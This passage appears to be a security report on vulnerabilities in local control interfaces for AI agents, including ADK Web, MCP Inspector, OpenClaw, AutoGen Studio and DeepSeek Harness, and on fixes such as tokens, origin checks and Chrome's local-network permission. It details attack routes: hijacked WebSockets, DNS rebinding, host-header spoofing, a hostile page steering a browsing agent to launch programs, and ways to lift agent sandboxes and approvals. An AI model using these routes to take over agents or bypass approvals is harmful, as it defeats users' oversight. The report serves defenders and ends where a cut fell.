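The interface, ADK Web, is a page where developers can chat with an agent and invoke tools through it, view and change the state of a session, inspect every event in a run, and visually design agents and change how they work. Google's *Use the Web Interface* warns that it is only for development and debugging, not for production.

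In April 2026 Google disclosed CVE-2026-4810, a vulnerability that combined missing authentication with code injection. Anyone who could connect to an affected server could send it text that it would run as code, without having to log in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) gives the vulnerability a severity score of 10, the maximum.

Google told users to redeploy production servers with the repaired toolkit and upgrade any local copy of ADK Web, according to the original record reproduced in GCVE (2026). Production servers needed the repair despite the warning to keep ADK Web out of production.

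Google's release notes for one of the repaired versions, reposted as NewReleases' *github google/adk-python v2.0.0a2* (2026), suggest an explanation. Servers now accept requests for the visual builder only when the web interface is turned on, which implies that they previously accepted them even when it was off. Deployments on Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running containers, are also no longer open to the public internet by default.

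The notes don't connect either change to CVE-2026-4810. But if this reading is right, a customer who followed the warning and never switched on ADK Web could still have had part of it running at a public address, because the software didn't enforce the warning.

Three other repairs concerned the builder or the loading of agent designs:

- A caller without a login could read arbitrary files through the builder, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-79707* (2026). The entry appeared in September, although it links to release notes from January.
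- Agent configurations loaded through the web interface could cause the server to run commands, as Aikido's *google-adk is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026) reports.
- The builder's file tools could reach files outside their intended folder until Google blocked this in version 2.2.0, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github google/adk-python v2.2.0*.

Google disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-79696, in September. Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python* (2026) reproduces its record, which again gives a score of 10. A remote caller could run code without logging in by having ADK Web replay a specially prepared test session. The flaw affected only systems that also had pytest, a common development tool for testing Python programs.

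According to the record, the flaw came from an incomplete denylist, a list of things that a program refuses. This one covered parts of Python's standard library. Such a list is hard to complete, as Hardy found at Tymshare, and installing another package may add other dangerous items. Allowing only the few items that a test session needs would usually be safer, because the program would refuse anything the developer overlooked.

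| Flaw in ADK | Affected versions | Fixed in | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reading through the builder (CVE-2026-79707) | 1.9.0 to 1.21.0 | 1.22.0 | OSV |
| Missing authentication and code injection (CVE-2026-4810) | 1.7.0 up to but not including 1.28.1; 2.0.0a1 | 1.28.1; 2.0.0a2 | GitLab |
| Commands run from agent configurations | 0.0.1 to 1.31.0 | 1.31.1 | Aikido |
| Code run from a replayed test session (CVE-2026-79696) | 2.0.0 to 2.6.0 | 2.7.0 | Lutra Security |

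ADK's series of repairs doesn't by itself show that it is worse than its competitors. Researchers examine popular software more closely, and SmythOS's record is shorter partly because its vendor didn't respond. These records also contain no evidence that attackers used the two most severe flaws. GCVE recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-4810 in April, and HOL's *CVE 2026 79696 remote code execution in google adk for python* found no source that marked CVE-2026-79696 as exploited by October 24.

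However, each repair closed only one way of misusing an interface that is powerful by design, so for the September flaw Google advised users both to upgrade and to keep ADK Web off the network. Keeping it off the network also protects against undiscovered flaws, at least when the caller is on another machine. It wouldn't help with some flaws in the toolkit, such as the forged tool confirmations in OSV's *CVE-2026-18236*.

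People who search vulnerability records for leftover debugging code could easily miss these three cases, because none is listed under CWE-489, the category for such code. NVD lists the SmythOS flaw under improper authentication, GitLab lists CVE-2026-4810 under missing authentication, and Lutra Security lists the September flaw under incomplete lists of disallowed inputs.

### Removing the listening interface

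A team can also keep a diagnostic feature and remove the connection that outsiders might use. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes this change in the debugger for Linglong, an open-source service for running agents. The debugger is a small component that a developer adds to an ordinary program so that an AI agent can investigate errors while the relevant data is still in memory.

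In an earlier version, the component opened an HTTP inspector inside the failing program. This developer interface listened on a port for requests, and the agent queried it with shell commands. Any other program able to connect to the port could query it too.

The current version has no such port. The failing program contacts the Linglong service itself, and the exchange works as follows:

1. The program sends the service a description of the error and a list of six inspection tools.
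2. The service passes these to a model, which may write a call to one of the tools.
3. The service can't run the tool, so it ends the request and returns the call to the program.
4. The program runs the tool and sends back the result under the same session identifier, and the model continues.

The program repeats the exchange up to 80 times by default. Because the program starts every exchange, an outsider can no longer get its data just by connecting and asking for it. The change also avoids conflicts between programs that try to use the same port.

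Zhang and Jiang write that the design "preserves a powerful authority channel", because requests written by a model still control operations inside the program. Five of the six tools reveal state, such as recent errors and the values of variables. The sixth evaluates an expression in the live program, so it can call functions and change state. It is on by default, though a developer can turn it off. Linglong has no sandbox or approval step for individual tools.

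The main concern therefore shifts from anyone who could reach the port to anyone who controls the Linglong service or can influence what its model writes. An error report can include text from the program's users, such as a badly formed order or message, so an outsider might be able to get instructions to the model that way. Zhang and Jiang don't test this. Their 40 automated tests of the debugger and its tool calls check, for example, whether every pending call gets a result, but don't measure resistance to attack.

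The service needs its own protection. If an operator turns off authentication, any client that can reach the service can use whatever access it provides, including access to other machines connected to it.

Turning off expression evaluation would leave the debugger with only tools meant for reading. This would give the agent much less authority, but could still expose secrets. The variables in a failing program can contain passwords or customers' data, and Zhang and Jiang warn that the debugger's safeguards, which shorten long values and skip variables with certain names, don't reliably remove this information before it reaches the model.

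## How outsiders reach an interface on the user's own machine

Linglong's old inspector listened on a port of the developer's own computer. The danger of such a port depends partly on its reachability, meaning which callers can get a request to it, directly or through another program. A caller who reaches an interface may still have to log in, but developers often give local interfaces weak checks or none because they expect only the user to reach them.

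### Three routes to a local port

A wrong network binding is the simplest route. The address a program binds to determines where it accepts connections. A program bound to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, accepts connections only from the same machine, while one bound to the wildcard address, 0.0.0.0, accepts them from every network the computer is connected to, including a café's wifi.

Backslash Security found hundreds of MCP servers with serious misconfigurations (The Hacker News, 2025). Some accepted connections from anyone on the local network because of a wildcard binding, and some let callers run commands on the machine. A server with both faults would let anyone on the same network take control of the machine.

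Running a program in a container adds a second binding. The program normally has to accept connections from outside the container, so developers bind it to the wildcard address and then choose which of the computer's own addresses lead to the container. The Model Context Protocol documentation for MCP Inspector warns that if developers don't specify loopback at this second step, the tool becomes available on all the computer's networks.

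A tunnel or reverse proxy can expose a program even when it is correctly bound to accept only local connections. A tunnel carries connections from a public address to a port on the user's machine, which is useful for showing a colleague unfinished work or reaching an agent at home from a phone. A reverse proxy accepts requests from outside and forwards them to a local program. In both cases, the outside requests reach the program through a local connection, so it accepts them.

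The third route is a web page open in the user's browser. The browser runs on the user's computer, so code written by whoever made the page can connect to loopback. Nobody has to change a setting or set up a tunnel. Attackers could use this route to exploit the main flaws described below, one in MCP Inspector and two in OpenClaw.

### What the same-origin policy leaves open

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading data from another unless the other server permits it. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port, so a news site and an agent's control page on localhost have different origins. A server gives permission through labelled fields in its replies, a system called Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS).

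Browsers send many simple requests of this kind straight away and only withhold the reply from the script. If the request tells a local program to do something, the program may already have done it. This is cross-site request forgery, in which one website causes the user's browser to send an unwanted request to another service. Before sending some other kinds of request, the browser checks that the server allows them. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) describes the browser as blocking such requests, which is true only of the kinds it checks first.

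An attacker can also try to make a local service appear to belong to the attacker's own site. The owner of a domain name decides which network address it leads to. In DNS rebinding, the attacker changes their domain's address to one on the user's machine. The browser still treats the domain as the same origin, because an origin contains the name and not the address. A local service can guard against this by rejecting requests whose host name isn't on its list of accepted names.

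WebSocket connections are less protected because browsers don't apply CORS to them, even though each one begins with an ordinary web request. The browser adds an Origin header naming the site the page came from, and the server decides whether to accept the connection. If the server doesn't check the header, the page can both send messages and read the replies. This helps an attacker take over an agent, since using a control interface usually takes several exchanges.

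For requests from web pages, the Origin header is better evidence of where a request came from than SmythOS's debugging headers were, because the browser sets it and the page's script can't change it. Other programs can set the header to anything, so it isn't evidence of where their requests came from.

### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector consists mainly of a web page, where the developer fills in forms to call an MCP server's tools, and a proxy on the same machine that passes those calls to the server. The proxy can also start programs, because many MCP servers are local programs that have to be running before anyone can test them.

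Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not authenticate the page. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), unauthenticated requests could therefore launch commands through the proxy. A malicious website could send such a request from the developer's browser and run code on the developer's machine, even if the proxy listened only on loopback. Oligo Security demonstrated the attack by combining the missing check with an old flaw in how browsers handle one special network address.

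OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.4. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) rates it at 9.6 under an older version of the scoring system and credits Rémy Marot of Tenable, another security company, with finding it. Lumelsky (2025) writes in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that Oligo reported the flaw to Anthropic on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had reported it on 26 March. Version 0.14.1 appeared on 13 June, about eleven weeks after the first report.

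Since that version, the proxy has required a session token, a secret value that the genuine Inspector page has and other websites don't. It also checks the origin and host name of each request, which blocks both cross-site request forgery and DNS rebinding. Lumelsky advises developers to look for more than one copy of the Inspector, since some projects install their own.

The token protects against a hostile website because the same-origin policy stops the website from reading it off the Inspector's page. It protects much less against someone who can load that page directly. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the page discloses its token, which is one reason for the documentation's warning about containers. Carelessly binding the Inspector to a network address could therefore give someone else on the network both the interface and the token needed to use it.

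The Inspector now binds to loopback by default and refuses the wildcard address unless the developer turns on a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY". Developers can replace the default list of permitted origins but can't turn off the origin check. They can still turn off authentication, though the documentation warns against doing so on anything other people can reach.

A later flaw shows the limits of both checks. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package*, an untrusted MCP server could insert a script into the Inspector's page, and the script could then use the proxy to run commands. The script shares the page's origin and can presumably obtain the page's token. The fix, in version 0.16.6, had to stop the script from running.

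### Two flaws in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's gateway required callers to present a credential, either a long random token or a password chosen by the user. Two flaws disclosed in February 2026 let a website get past this check, one by obtaining the token and the other by guessing the password.

The first, CVE-2026-25253, was in the Control UI, the web page for managing the gateway. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) explains that the page took a gateway address from the link that opened it, automatically connected to that address without checking it, and sent the stored token. Following a malicious link or visiting a malicious site could therefore send the user's token to an attacker's server.

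With the token, the attacker could act as the gateway's operator and change its sandbox settings and tool rules. The attacker could therefore remove restrictions and then use whatever they had blocked. The flaw affected any installation whose user had logged in to the Control UI. Binding the gateway to loopback didn't help, because the user's browser made the outgoing connection and could serve as a bridge back to the gateway.

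GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8. Since version 2026.1.29, users have had to confirm a new gateway address before the Control UI connects to it. The gateway's check had worked as intended by accepting a valid token, but the Control UI mistakenly let a link determine where the token was sent, which made it a confused deputy.

Oasis Security, which sells identity-management software, disclosed the second flaw on 26 February and named it ClawJacked. Its *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a malicious page opens a WebSocket to the gateway, guesses the password and takes control of the agent. The page's owner can then read logs, give the agent instructions and use it to run commands on any connected device.

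OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) lists three missing checks:

- The gateway did not check the Origin header for some types of client, and it relied on each client to state its own type.
- It did not limit failed password attempts from loopback.
- It approved new devices on loopback automatically, although a user normally has to confirm them.

The last two gaps came from trusting local connections. The missing limit on guesses did the most to expose the password. Luz measured more than 300 guesses a second from a script in a browser, fast enough to try a list of 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. The gateway normally allowed 10 attempts a minute and imposed a five-minute lockout on anyone who exceeded that. At 10 attempts a minute, the same list would take almost 17 hours, and the user would have to keep the page open throughout.

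Version 2026.2.25 closed all three gaps for connections from browsers. The OpenClaw team released it within 24 hours of Oasis's report.

OpenClaw's advisory describes the flaw as serious but conditional, because the user had to open a malicious page and use a password that an attacker could guess. This is more accurate than Oasis's claim that any website could take full control without user interaction. An installation that used a long random token was not open to this attack, but until January's update the other flaw could have exposed that token.

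The severity scores differ too. OSV lists 7.5 and 5.7 for ClawJacked, while NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* lists 7.5 from VulnCheck, a security company. Under the newest version of the scoring system, the 5.7 is based on an attacker who already has local access and some privileges, while VulnCheck's 7.5 is based on a remote attacker with no privileges. VulnCheck's assumption fits better because the malicious page's author needs no prior access to the user's computer.

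| | Leaked token | ClawJacked |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-25253 | CVE-2026-32025 |
| How an attacker gets in | Receives the user's token | Guesses the user's password |
| What the user has to do | Follow a malicious link or visit a malicious site after logging in to the Control UI | Open a malicious page while the gateway uses a guessable password |
| Main repair | Confirmation of a new gateway address | Origin checks, limits on guesses and device approval for browser connections |
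| Fixed in | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |

Some accounts treat these flaws as one. An article on longform.social, for example, describes ClawJacked under the number CVE-2026-25253. A user who looks up that number will find version 2026.1.29 listed as the fix, but that version is still vulnerable to ClawJacked.

### Chrome's permission for local connections

The fixes to OpenClaw and the Inspector each protect one program, but a browser can protect many local programs at once by blocking the request. Chrome does this through a permission called Local Network Access.

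Google (2025) divides destinations into three kinds. Loopback is the user's own machine, a local address belongs to a private network such as the one in a home or office, and every other address is public. In the launch notice for the permission, Thompson (2025), in *Intent to Ship*, defines a local network request as one from a public website to a local or loopback address, or from a local website to loopback. Chrome then handles a connection roughly as follows:

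1. A page asks to connect somewhere, and Chrome works out which kind of address the destination has.
2. If this makes it a local network request, Chrome checks that the page is a secure context, which in most cases means that it arrived over an encrypted connection. If not, Chrome rejects the request without asking the user.
3. Chrome looks for an existing decision about the site, made by the user or by an organization that manages the browser.
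4. If there is none, Chrome asks the user, and makes the connection only if the user agrees.

Under an earlier design, Private Network Access, Chrome sent the local device a preliminary request, and the device had to opt in. The new design requires permission from the user or an administrator, and neither the website nor the local program can waive that requirement. This also protects old programs that nobody updates.

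Chrome users could try the permission from version 138, in June 2025. Chrome's developers planned to turn it on for everyone in version 141, but moved the launch to version 142 after finding a bug that could break the login pages of some public wifi networks on Android. At launch, the permission covered ordinary web requests and pages embedded in other pages, but not WebSockets, so a page could still try to contact OpenClaw's gateway without any prompt.

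Version 145 split the permission into one for the local network and one for loopback, as Chao (2026) had announced in January in another *Intent to Ship* notice. The split makes the prompt easier to understand. The earlier prompt read "Look for and connect to any device on your local network", according to the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission*. A user whose agent runs on the same laptop might not have realized that this included the agent. The newer loopback prompt reads "Access other apps and services on this device", according to QZ Tray, whose locally installed program exchanges data with websites.

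Chrome extended the restriction to WebSockets in version 147, which reached the general public on 7 April, according to Google's *Chrome 147* (2026). QZ Tray confirms that this version prompts users before a site opens a WebSocket to localhost. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, added WebSockets because they are open to many of the same attacks as ordinary requests (*Intent to Ship* notice on WebSockets). The developers planned the same restriction in version 147 for WebTransport, a newer type of connection, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship* notice of February 2026.

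A user of Chrome 147 who opened a page built to carry out the ClawJacked attack would therefore see a prompt before the page could make its first password guess. That protection arrived almost six weeks after Oasis disclosed the flaw and about as long after OpenClaw fixed it, so it helped users who had not updated OpenClaw the most.

The permission would protect less against the token leak. The Control UI sent the token from the user's machine to a public server, and Chrome's definition covers only connections in the other direction. Chrome would prompt the user before a public page could use the stolen token to contact a gateway on loopback. But if the gateway was also open to the network, the attacker could connect to it without a browser.

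### What the permission does not cover

Even in Chrome, it doesn't cover several kinds of connection. One is following a link to a local address, since Chrome treats this like typing in the address of a home router's settings page. In the discussion below his announcement, Thompson confirmed that such navigation was out of scope. A malicious link can therefore still open a local control page, so the page has to treat the link's contents as untrusted.

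Chrome also treats a page opened from a file on the user's disk as if it came from localhost, so the permission doesn't apply to it. Android apps can display web pages through a component called WebView, which grants the permission automatically because it can't yet prompt the user. The permission still didn't cover WebRTC, which browsers use for calls and direct data transfer, when Google published its explanation in June 2025, and the notices for version 147 don't list it as covered.

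Permissions that users have already granted may be a larger gap in practice. The loopback permission is given to a site and covers the whole machine, not just one program. Someone who lets a company's website contact QZ Tray has also let it try the ports of an agent on the same computer. An attacker who later takes over the website can use that permission without Chrome prompting the user again.

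Organizations can grant the permission in advance, and one setting grants it to every site. They have some reason to do so, because the launch disrupted legitimate software. In November 2025, a developer reported that version 142 had interfered with a Microsoft login component in internal web applications. Administrators could fix this problem at much lower risk by allowing only the affected sites, since allowing every site returns the browser to its old behaviour.

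Other browsers have moved at different speeds. Luz expected Edge to behave like Chrome, whose underlying code it shares. Firefox began its rollout in January 2026 with users who had chosen strict tracking protection. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual extension to other desktop users in versions 151 to 153, with Android to follow. Mozilla's *Firefox Beta and Developer Edition Release Notes* (2026) for version 154, dated 22 July, list WebSockets as newly covered, and CyberInsider reports that the finished version covers them too.

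Safari had no such prompt in July 2026. Luz found in February that Safari blocked the connection ClawJacked needed, because it doesn't let an encrypted page open an unencrypted WebSocket, even to the user's own machine. The rule doesn't apply to unencrypted pages.

Work on a fuller check has started in WebKit, Safari's engine. *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, 2026) proposes code that refuses any request needing the user's consent until WebKit has a way to ask for it. A related change, *Widen IPAddressSpace to distinguish loopback from other local addresses* (Gower, 2026), prepares WebKit to treat loopback more permissively than the rest of the local network. If Safari ships the check in that form, an agent on a user's laptop could have less protection than a printer on the same network.

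Browser permissions only restrict browsers. A stranger's laptop on the same café wifi can connect directly to a port with a wildcard binding. A program already running on the user's machine can connect to loopback ports, and so can an agent with shell access unless its sandbox prevents it.

OpenClaw's command-line program had the same flaw as the Control UI, though it didn't involve a browser. According to GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026), published in March, the program could find a gateway during remote setup and save its address without asking the user to confirm that the gateway was trustworthy. The program could then send the user's credentials to an impostor.

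## Why a local address does not identify the caller

OpenClaw's gateway put no limit on password guesses from loopback and approved new devices there automatically. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, trace flaws of this kind in OpenClaw to the assumption that all connections from localhost are legitimate. Developers of many other local tools have made the same inference, which has two premises:

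1. The request came from this computer.
2. Only the user sends requests from this computer.

The conclusion is that the user sent the request, so the program doesn't need to ask who is calling.

### Testing the inference

A server can get the address at the other end of a connection from its operating system. A caller on another machine can't easily fake a loopback address there, but the address only identifies the program that connected directly to the server, which may be a tunnel or reverse proxy. Some servers instead read the address from the request itself, which is weaker still because the caller writes the request.

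The second premise is false on most computers. People who have accounts on the same machine can normally all connect to its loopback ports. Even a laptop with one owner runs programs from many companies, a browser that executes code from every site it opens, and perhaps an agent that follows instructions it found in an email.

A local request may not reflect the user's intent even when the user's own program made it. A browser or agent may be acting on someone else's instructions, which makes it a confused deputy.

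A local interface needs a login to keep out callers with less authority than the interface offers. A web page can't normally start programs on the user's computer, and neither can a stranger connecting through a tunnel, but both gain that ability if they reach an unprotected control interface. Developers have a reasonable argument for leaving local interfaces open, but it applies only to malicious programs that already run with all of the user's privileges. A login would hardly slow these programs down, because they can already read the user's files and start other programs.

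Accepting connections only on loopback is still worthwhile because it shuts out other machines on the network. Corgea's *@arikusi/deepseek-mcp-server* is an advisory about an MCP server that accepted callers without a login. It recommends authentication as the repair and describes loopback binding as defence in depth, an extra layer in case another protection fails.

### AutoGen Studio and the agent's browser

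In June 2026 Microsoft published an analysis of AutoGen Studio, a prototyping tool for agents built with AutoGen, a toolkit from Microsoft Research. Like MCP Inspector's proxy, Studio had a control interface that could start programs as MCP servers, so anyone who could use it could run code on the developer's machine. Microsoft's researchers found three weaknesses in it and named the attack that combines them AutoJack:

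- The interface decided whom to trust by origin, and its list of trusted origins contained only the local machine.
- It required no login. Studio's authentication code skipped this interface because its developers expected the interface to do its own check, but nobody had written one.
- It started any program that a request named, without comparing it with a list of permitted programs.

A developer could easily overlook the missing login because turning on one of the several login systems Studio supports would have protected the rest of the product but not this interface.

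The attack required an agent with a web browser on the same computer as Studio. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent assigned to summarize web pages opened a hostile page, and the page's script connected to Studio. Studio then started the Windows calculator, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program, under the developer's account. The developer didn't have to approve anything. An attacker could have steered the agent to the page with a planted link or with instructions hidden in other text.

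Checking the origin is a sound defence against a hostile site that a person opens in their own browser. Microsoft argues that the check fails for an agent because the agent's browser runs on the same machine, so whatever it loads inherits the machine's local identity.

This is convincing for agents that can also run code, since programs other than browsers can send a false origin, as Fette's 2011 WebSocket standard warns. It is less clear for a page in an agent's browser. A browser normally reports the site a page came from, regardless of who controls the browser, so Studio should have received the hostile site's name and refused the connection. Microsoft doesn't explain why this didn't happen, but it classifies the weakness as missing origin validation, so Studio may not have enforced its list as the analysis describes.

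Even a correct origin would show the server only which site a page came from, not whether the developer wanted it opened. When an agent does the browsing, there may be nobody to answer a browser's permission prompt.

The maintainers made two fixes. Studio's server now stores the details of the program to start and issues a one-time identifier for them. The WebSocket accepts only identifiers the server has issued, so a caller can't supply its own program when it connects. The interface now also requires the same authentication as the rest of Studio.

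The second repair doesn't help a developer who has turned authentication off, which Studio allows. Microsoft also doesn't describe any new limit on which programs an authenticated caller can start, although it recommends such a limit to people who build on AutoGen. It advises developers to put Studio behind a proxy that requires a login on every path, and to keep it off any machine where an agent opens untrusted pages.

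Probably few people were exposed. Microsoft reported no attacks, and the vulnerable interface is not in the stable version (0.4.2.2) on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. The Hacker News (2026) found the interface in two test releases of the next version on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, although Microsoft stated that it had never been in a PyPI release. The usual installation command skips test releases unless the user asks for one.

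The later of the two test releases appeared on 23 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *autogenstudio*. The fix came more than seven months later, on 11 March 2026, according to Morph's copy of the project's change log. In June, PyPI still had no fixed version, so anyone using a test release had to install the fixed source code from GitHub.

### DeepSeek Harness and an address written by the caller

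DeepSeek Harness is an open-source wrapper for coding agents from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its control interface on the user's machine lets a caller give the agent commands, change its approval rules and read stored conversations.

The server was supposed to accept only local callers. According to VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness &lt; 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing*, it checked only the host name in the request, not where the connection came from. Someone with no password or key could therefore pose as a local caller and take full control of the agent, including lifting its confinement and turning off its requests for approval.

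Checking the host name may have begun as a reasonable defence against DNS rebinding, since a page's script can't change the host name the browser sends. But other programs can send any host name they like, so the check can't authenticate callers in general.

VulnCheck rates the flaw, CVE-2026-82533, at 9.4, assuming an attacker on the network who has no account. If the harness accepts connections only on loopback, that attacker would also need a tunnel, a proxy or some program on the machine to carry the request.

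OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026), published on 8 September, lists four early versions as affected, from 0.1.0-rc.7 to 0.1.1-rc.2. DeepSeek fixed the flaw in 0.1.2-alpha.1. Neither record describes the repair. If the server now checks the connection's real address, a caller can no longer get in by claiming a false one, but a tunnel would still make a remote caller appear local. Software inside the agent's sandbox could reach the same interface, so the sandbox's protection depended on an address check that did not identify the caller.

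### Two incomplete checks in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's gateway did ask callers for credentials. Two flaws from early 2026 came from what it did with the answers.

One flaw concerned device identity, which shows that a request comes from a particular device. A new device normally has to be paired, meaning the user approves it once and the gateway stores the approval. A client that proved it had the gateway's shared secret could skip this step. But OSV's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026) explains that the gateway skipped it as soon as a client sent any token, before checking whether the token was correct.

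Some gateways also admitted people through Tailscale, a service that joins computers into a private network, without checking the shared secret. A caller could get into these gateways with a false token and no approved device, and in some versions and configurations could obtain an operator's access. The false token would have done little harm if the gateway had always checked it later.

Since version 2026.2.2, a client can skip the device check only after the gateway has confirmed its token or password. Someone who connects through Tailscale without a confirmed token or password has to use an approved device.

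OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) rates this flaw's severity at 9.8, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) rates it at 8.1 under the same generation of the scoring system. The lower score seems closer to the risk described in OpenClaw's advisory, which says the flaw affects only certain setups and that there is typically nobody to exploit it if only trusted people can reach the gateway.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-22172, was in authorization. A client that had logged in with the shared token or password could declare its own privileges, including an administrator's, and the gateway accepted them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) explains that the gateway hadn't tied these privileges to a device or to a trusted connection from the Control UI.

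The caller needed the shared secret, so Li, Shu and colleagues overstate the flaw when they describe it as bypassing authentication entirely. The flaw mattered most when somebody had given that secret to a program for a narrow task. The program, or anyone who took it over, could then administer the whole gateway. OSV's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.4.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.12. According to Averlon's *GHSA-rqpp-rjj8-7wv8*, when a connection uses the shared secret from outside the Control UI, the gateway now removes any privileges that it hasn't itself tied to the client.

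The same mistake turned up in other ways of connecting:

- Control UI sessions that came through a trusted proxy could keep privileges they had claimed without a device identity, until version 2026.3.22 (OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* has the details).
- A client that presented itself as a backend service could reconnect as an administrator in versions up to 2026.3.24, as Mondoo's *Gateway Backend Reconnect lets Non-Admin Operator Scopes Self-Claim operator.admin* reports.
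- The gateway still accepted some claimed privileges from Control UI clients behind a trusted proxy before comparing them with what it had approved. OSV's *CVE-2026-53821* (2026) lists version 2026.5.18 as the fix.

These repairs suggest that the gateway assigned privileges separately for different kinds of connection, so fixing one left the others vulnerable. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would require the same rule for all of them.

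### What sound authentication needs

A control interface needs evidence of identity that the caller can't make up. The most common kind is a long random token, like the one MCP Inspector's proxy now requires. Infosec Institute's *WebSocket security issues* recommends creating a new random token for each session and having the server verify it as the connection opens.

Such a token is practically impossible to guess. One with 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attacker would have to try 2¹²⁷ of them on average. At 300 guesses a second, roughly the rate at which a browser script could test passwords against OpenClaw, that would take about 1.8 × 10²⁸ years.

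For developers, the extra work is mostly in delivering and storing the token. Schneider points out in *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)* that the WebSocket standard doesn't prescribe a way to authenticate clients. Each team therefore has to choose one and build it into every client. Scripts that used to connect without a token stop working until somebody updates them. The team also has to keep the token out of logs, links and any page a stranger can load.

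Developers can add authentication to somebody else's product, but it can take a lot of work. dshed, an independent desktop application for DeepSeek Harness, puts a local proxy in front of the harness and requires a token for each session. This protects the harness only if other callers can't connect to it directly.

Socket lists an add-on that gives the harness a login page for access over a network. Its normal setup requires a Linux server, a separate proxy program, an administrator account and, for an encrypted connection, a certificate. It also requires version 0.1.0-rc.7 of the harness's web interface. If that number refers to the same release as in OSV's record, the administrator would be relying on the proxy to keep strangers away from a vulnerable harness.

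The operating system can also identify a caller. On Linux and macOS, programs on the same machine can communicate through a local socket, a connection point that appears as a file, and the server can get the caller's account from the operating system. Windows has a similar mechanism called a named pipe. The user has no password to remember, and the caller can't forge that account information.

However, developers have to write and test this separately for different operating systems. Web pages can't open these connections, so a product with a browser interface still needs a port with its own login. The operating system also reports only the caller's account, which doesn't distinguish the user from an agent running under the same account.

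Explicit pairing ties access to a device that the user has approved. If a device is lost, the user can remove it without changing everyone else's password. But developers have to build an approval screen, store the list of devices and provide a way for users to regain access if they lose their only approved device. Pairing is especially awkward on a server with no screen. OpenClaw had saved users the approval step by automatically approving loopback connections.

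Products that let users choose a password must limit guesses, including those from local callers. This is difficult because every program on the machine may appear to the server under the same address. If the server blocks that address after ten failures, a hostile page can lock the user out. A delay that grows with each failure is less disruptive but still slows the user down. A long random token avoids most of this problem because guessing it is impractical.

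Finally, the server has to decide what an identified caller may do. Suppose a client requests a set of privileges Q, and the server's own records list an approved set A for it. The server should grant only Q ∩ A, the privileges in both sets. In CVE-2026-22172, the server granted all of Q. A client with no record should get no privileges, because its A is empty. A client can still request fewer privileges than it was approved for, which is useful for a program that only needs to read.

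Developers have to maintain those records and give users a way to change them. OpenClaw's fix for reconnecting clients requires a new pairing when a client requests more than its approved privileges. Stricter rules can also break working integrations. For example, a script that administered the gateway with only the shared password may have lost that access in version 2026.3.12.

OpenClaw has kept one exception. People who open the Control UI with the shared secret count as trusted operators by design, according to GitLab's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* (2026). This simple arrangement suits one person with one gateway, but a team that shares the secret can't give its members different privileges in the Control UI or remove one member without changing the secret for everyone.

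The table compares how far four checks, each used alone, would stop various callers from using a control interface.

| Caller | Accepting only loopback connections | Checking the origin | Requiring a random token | Checking the account through a local socket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger on the same wifi | Stops them | Fails if they write their own requests | Stops them unless the token leaks | Stops them |
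| A hostile page in the user's browser | Fails | Stops it | Stops it unless the token leaks | Stops it |
| A stranger using a tunnel to the interface | Fails | Fails if they write their own requests | Stops them unless the token leaks | Fails, because the server sees the tunnel program's account |
| An agent with code tools under the user's account | Fails | Fails | Fails if the agent can read the token | Fails |
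| An agent with code tools under its own account | Fails | Fails | Stops it if only the user's account can read the token | Stops it |

Microsoft therefore recommends running a browsing agent under a different operating-system account from the developer's, or in a container or virtual machine. The developer then has to deliberately share the project's files with the agent and give it separate credentials for any service it needs.

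## Tool calls and approvals that did not come from the model or the user

A server can identify its caller correctly and still run a tool call that no model wrote, or accept an approval that no person gave. Suppose a librarian logs in to the library's assistant, and a program on the librarian's computer uses that login to send the server a prewritten call to an editing tool. The login is genuine, but it isn't evidence that the model chose the edit or that the librarian wanted it.

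Provenance is evidence of where a tool call or an approval came from. Authentication establishes who is calling, so it can't replace provenance when a rule depends on how a request arose. For example, the library might require a librarian to read and approve the exact change before the edit tool runs.

Agents are prone to this confusion because wrappers store the model's tool calls in the same list of messages as the user's questions. Many products let the caller supply part of that list so that a conversation can continue after a pause. If the wrapper decides what to run by reading the list, anyone who can add a message may be able to add a tool call.

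### The CoreBreak flaws

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of Stealth, presented a group of such flaws at the security conference Black Hat USA on 5 August 2026. They named the pattern CoreBreak. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes how it affected products from three companies under quite different conditions.

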